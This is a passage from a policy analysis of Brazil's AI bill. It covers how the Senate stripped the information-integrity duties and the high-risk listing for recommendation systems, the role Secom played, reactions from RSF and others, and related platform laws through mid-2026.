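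Secom also wanted international backing for the concept. Brant told the deputies that the G20 leaders had endorsed it under Brazil's presidency, with the agreement of the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the European Union. In December 2024, around the time the Senate was cutting the concept back, the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted recommendations on it. Brazil signed them as a non-member.

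Brant called it a very solid concept founded in international law. But governments can agree that everyone should have access to reliable information without agreeing on how to check whether a company has done its part. The Brazilian clauses needed a way to check this, and the declarations did not provide one.

### The AI bill as a second route

At home, the government's main attempt to regulate platforms had already failed. Congresso em Foco reported that conservative deputies had held up the vote on the substance of PL 2630, the fake news bill, since 2023. In 2024 Arthur Lira, then president of the Chamber, said the bill was going nowhere because the opposition had successfully portrayed it as censorship. The government accepted that it could not reach a deal on the existing text, according to Congresso em Foco.

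Lira's solution was a new working group to write another version while the Senate dealt with AI. The Chamber never set up the group, and the government stopped treating the subject as a priority. That left the AI bill as one of the few active bills that could have placed duties on systems that recommend content.

It is less certain that Secom planned to use the bill this way. Brant did not present the bill as a substitute for PL 2630 at a Senate debate on 11 June 2024, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Gomes said at the same session that AI regulation had nothing to do with specific rules on fake news. Still, the high-risk entry for internet applications covered some of the same companies as PL 2630, and the opposition had reason to notice the overlap.

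Brant's speech also shows that Secom was an important adviser on the bill, but that other parts of the executive ran the negotiations. He said that 19 ministries had contributed to the government's position, and that the office of the president's chief of staff and Padilha's ministry had coordinated the work. Secom provided technical support and helped to put the position together. Brant singled out Vivian Mendes for her part in the coordination, and she is probably the aide named Vivian whom Chico Rodrigues later thanked.

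### A setback for Secom?

The press did not report the removal as a defeat for Secom in particular. Núcleo's investigation, which Rainforest Journalism Fund published in English, described a conflict between the executive and the large technology companies but did not mention Secom. Agência Brasil's report on the deal, which Brasil de Fato republished, did not mention Secom either. Brant and Secom do not appear to have commented publicly in December 2024.

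Calling the removal a setback for Secom is therefore a reasonable inference from the secretariat's role in promoting the concept, but Brant's June 2024 speech complicates it. He praised the bill for making information integrity one of the values that should guide AI systems, which is roughly what survived in article 2. He was vague about the high-risk list, saying that some entries had been added, others removed, and some adjustments might be needed. His clearest complaint was that the bill was "timid" about deepfakes.

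Zanatta's account of the talks is consistent with this. If the government insisted on keeping the concept in at least some sections, its minimum demand was probably the concept itself rather than any particular duty. The negotiators secured that minimum but lost most of the duties that the November text would have imposed on companies.

### Three views of the damage

Randolfe's claim that the principle was unharmed concerned only article 2. Fernandes, of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, also thought the surviving principle might limit the damage, but he told Agência Brasil that the deal "dehydrated" the text yet again, and called this a problem. According to Brasil de Fato, his colleague Paula Guedes said after the Senate vote that the bill guaranteed the minimum for the safe use of AI and that the Chamber should take up further amendments.

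Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, objected to a different part of the deal, the Senate's decision to leave the systems that moderate and recommend content to "potential future legislation". Bia Barbosa, its advocacy coordinator for Latin America, told Núcleo that information integrity should be about making the systems themselves more reliable, not making platforms moderate individual posts.

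Barbosa expanded on this point before the deputies in September 2025, arguing that highly personalised recommendations can leave people with fewer and less varied sources even when nothing in their feeds is false. Platforms earn money by keeping people engaged, which is a different aim from informing them. She said five billion people get information through Google and Meta every day.

This is a better argument for the high-risk entry than Costa's example of an unreliable AI-written article, because it concerns what recommendation systems do. But Barbosa also wanted reliable news sources to be more visible on platforms. Someone would have to decide which sources are reliable, and Marcos Rogério had already objected to that.

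### An example from an election

Suppose that a week before an election, a false claim spreads that the vote has moved to another day. A video platform's recommendation system shows clips repeating the claim to millions of people because viewers keep watching them, while a text generator gives the wrong date to voters who ask. The two systems would have had different duties under the bill.

| Duty | Recommendation system | Text generator |
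|---|---|---|
| Testing, records, measures against bias and impact assessment, as a high-risk system | Removed | Not automatic in either version |
| Mitigating risks to information integrity before release (article 31) | Did not apply | Removed |
| Documenting tests for foreseeable risks (article 30) | Does not apply | Kept, if the system poses systemic risk |
| Marking synthetic content with its origin (article 19) | Does not apply | Kept |
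| Reporting serious incidents (article 42) | Kept | Kept |

Under the November text, the platform would have had to assess how its recommendations affected fundamental rights, including political rights. It might have found that ranking videos by viewing time favoured alarming claims about the election, and changed the ranking.

The adopted text keeps little of this. The platform does not even have to make an initial assessment of its system's risk. Gomes told the committee on 5 December that this step had become good practice instead of an obligation, according to Senado Federal. The platform would have to report a serious incident, but by then many voters would have seen the clips. If the regulator wrote reporting criteria specifically for recommendation systems, a platform might challenge them under article 77.

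More of the duties that apply to the text generator remain. Wrong answers about voting are easy to foresee, so the developer could have complied with the deleted article 31 by testing the system with questions about voting and making it refer voters to the electoral authorities.

Article 30 is a partial substitute if the generator poses systemic risk, and a regulator could argue that misleading people about when to vote threatens a fundamental right. Developers whose systems do not pose systemic risk no longer have any comparable duty.

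A regulator would struggle to put the recommendation system back on the high-risk list. The criterion that fit best, risk to the democratic process, is no longer in the bill, and article 77 came from an amendment by Rogério that expressly mentions the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. A court might accept a narrow listing based on harm to children, but it would be less likely to accept one based on political videos, where the risk to freedom of expression is most obvious.

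A text generator would be easier to add. It answers one person's question and does not decide how other people's posts circulate, so article 77 is a weaker obstacle. Fernandes may therefore be right about some text generators, where the surviving principle can support a broad reading of article 30. For recommendation systems, almost no duty remains to be interpreted, and RSF's criticism is stronger.

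### What Secom asked for next

By September 2025, Brant was no longer contesting the Senate's decision, at least in public. He told the deputies that the challenge was to avoid dealing with disinformation in the bill. He said that the Senate had chosen this, that he was sure they meant to keep it that way, and that some questions belonged in other bills.

Barbosa spoke at the same hearing and asked for much more. She wanted the deputies to classify systems that provide access to news and information as high-risk and to delete article 77. She also asked them to keep information integrity in article 2, a request she admitted might seem unnecessary but thought essential because of the pressure on the bill. Brant made neither of her first two requests in his speech or slides.

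Brant concentrated on deepfakes instead. The presidency had set up a working group of 20 legal experts on the subject, and he presented its preliminary ideas. As Brant set them out in his slides, the changes would:

- give people a right to protection against the use of their image in deepfakes (article 5);
- strengthen the ban on deepfakes of child sexual abuse and extend it to intimate images made without consent (article 13);
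- require the marker on synthetic content to show whether the person portrayed had agreed, while protecting satire and parody (article 19);
- make developers responsible when their systems generate criminal deepfakes using public figures or brands (a new article).

Brant's main concern was fraud. He said that scams had affected about half of Brazilians, either directly or through close relatives. Criminals had used the images of politicians on both sides, including the right-wing deputy Nikolas Ferreira and finance minister Haddad. On the new liability rule, he argued that a social network does not necessarily know that a video is fake, whereas a user asks a generative system to create it. (The system may not recognise the request as fraudulent, however, and Brant accepted that the question of liability needed caution.)

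The new proposals largely avoid the objection that defeated the clauses in the Senate. Criminal law already defines fraud and child sexual abuse, so a regulator would not need to judge whether information was reliable. But the proposals cover much less, and would do little about a text generator that gives the wrong election date by mistake or a recommendation system that spreads misleading but lawful videos.

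Brant may have wanted more than he asked for, since an official trying to get a bill through a divided Chamber has reason to leave out demands that could stop it. But if Secom still wanted the deleted clauses restored, it left RSF to argue for them publicly.

The copyright chapter also preserved part of Secom's agenda that had little to do with platforms' recommendations. In June 2024 Brant had linked it to the sustainability of journalism, since professional news is one of generative AI's main sources of information. The National Federation of Journalists told the deputies that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, a fall of 18%. The federation wanted AI companies to pay for the articles they used.

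Copyright payments may not protect news as well as Secom hoped. Sérgio Branco, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, pointed out at the hearing that copyright does not protect facts, which are the raw material of journalism. A company could rewrite a story without infringing copyright and still benefit from the reporting behind it.

### Other routes to platform rules

Platform regulation returned to the political agenda soon after the Senate vote. In early 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would relax content moderation and called for Donald Trump's support against regulation abroad. Congresso em Foco reported that the Brazilian government then backed a bill on social networks from the evangelical caucus, which had been one of the main opponents of PL 2630. The choice was pragmatic because any bill on platform regulation needed conservative votes.

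In June 2025, before Congress acted, the Supreme Court ruled on the 2014 internet framework and expanded the situations in which platforms are liable for users' posts without a prior court order. Marcos Rogério had wanted only elected representatives to make such rules. The ruling only partly replaced what Secom lost. It increased the pressure on platforms to deal with illegal posts, but it did not recreate the AI bill's duties to test systems and assess their risks.

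Görgen (2025) argued in *Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais* that the ruling, American pressure on Brazil and a scandal over children online were creating the conditions for broader regulation. Felca, a Brazilian YouTuber, had started the scandal with a video about the sexualisation of minors on social networks.

Congress soon passed PL 2628, the children's bill that Damares had cited in December 2024 to explain the rejection of the PT's amendment. It requires platforms to take "reasonable" measures to keep children away from illegal or unsuitable content and provides for an autonomous authority to enforce the rules, according to Itabira Online. Lula signed the bill in September 2025.

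This law is the clearest gain made outside the AI bill, and it is the kind of specific legislation that article 77 calls for. But it protects minors, so the government cannot use it to deal with what adult voters see during an election. Its success also owed much to support from conservatives such as Damares, who had shown no similar interest in information integrity.

The Chamber of Deputies had still not voted on the AI bill by June 2026. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Secom's deepfake proposals could still be added to the text. RSF's demands would be harder to include, because the Senate had already removed the high-risk entry and added article 77, and Motta wanted its agreement.
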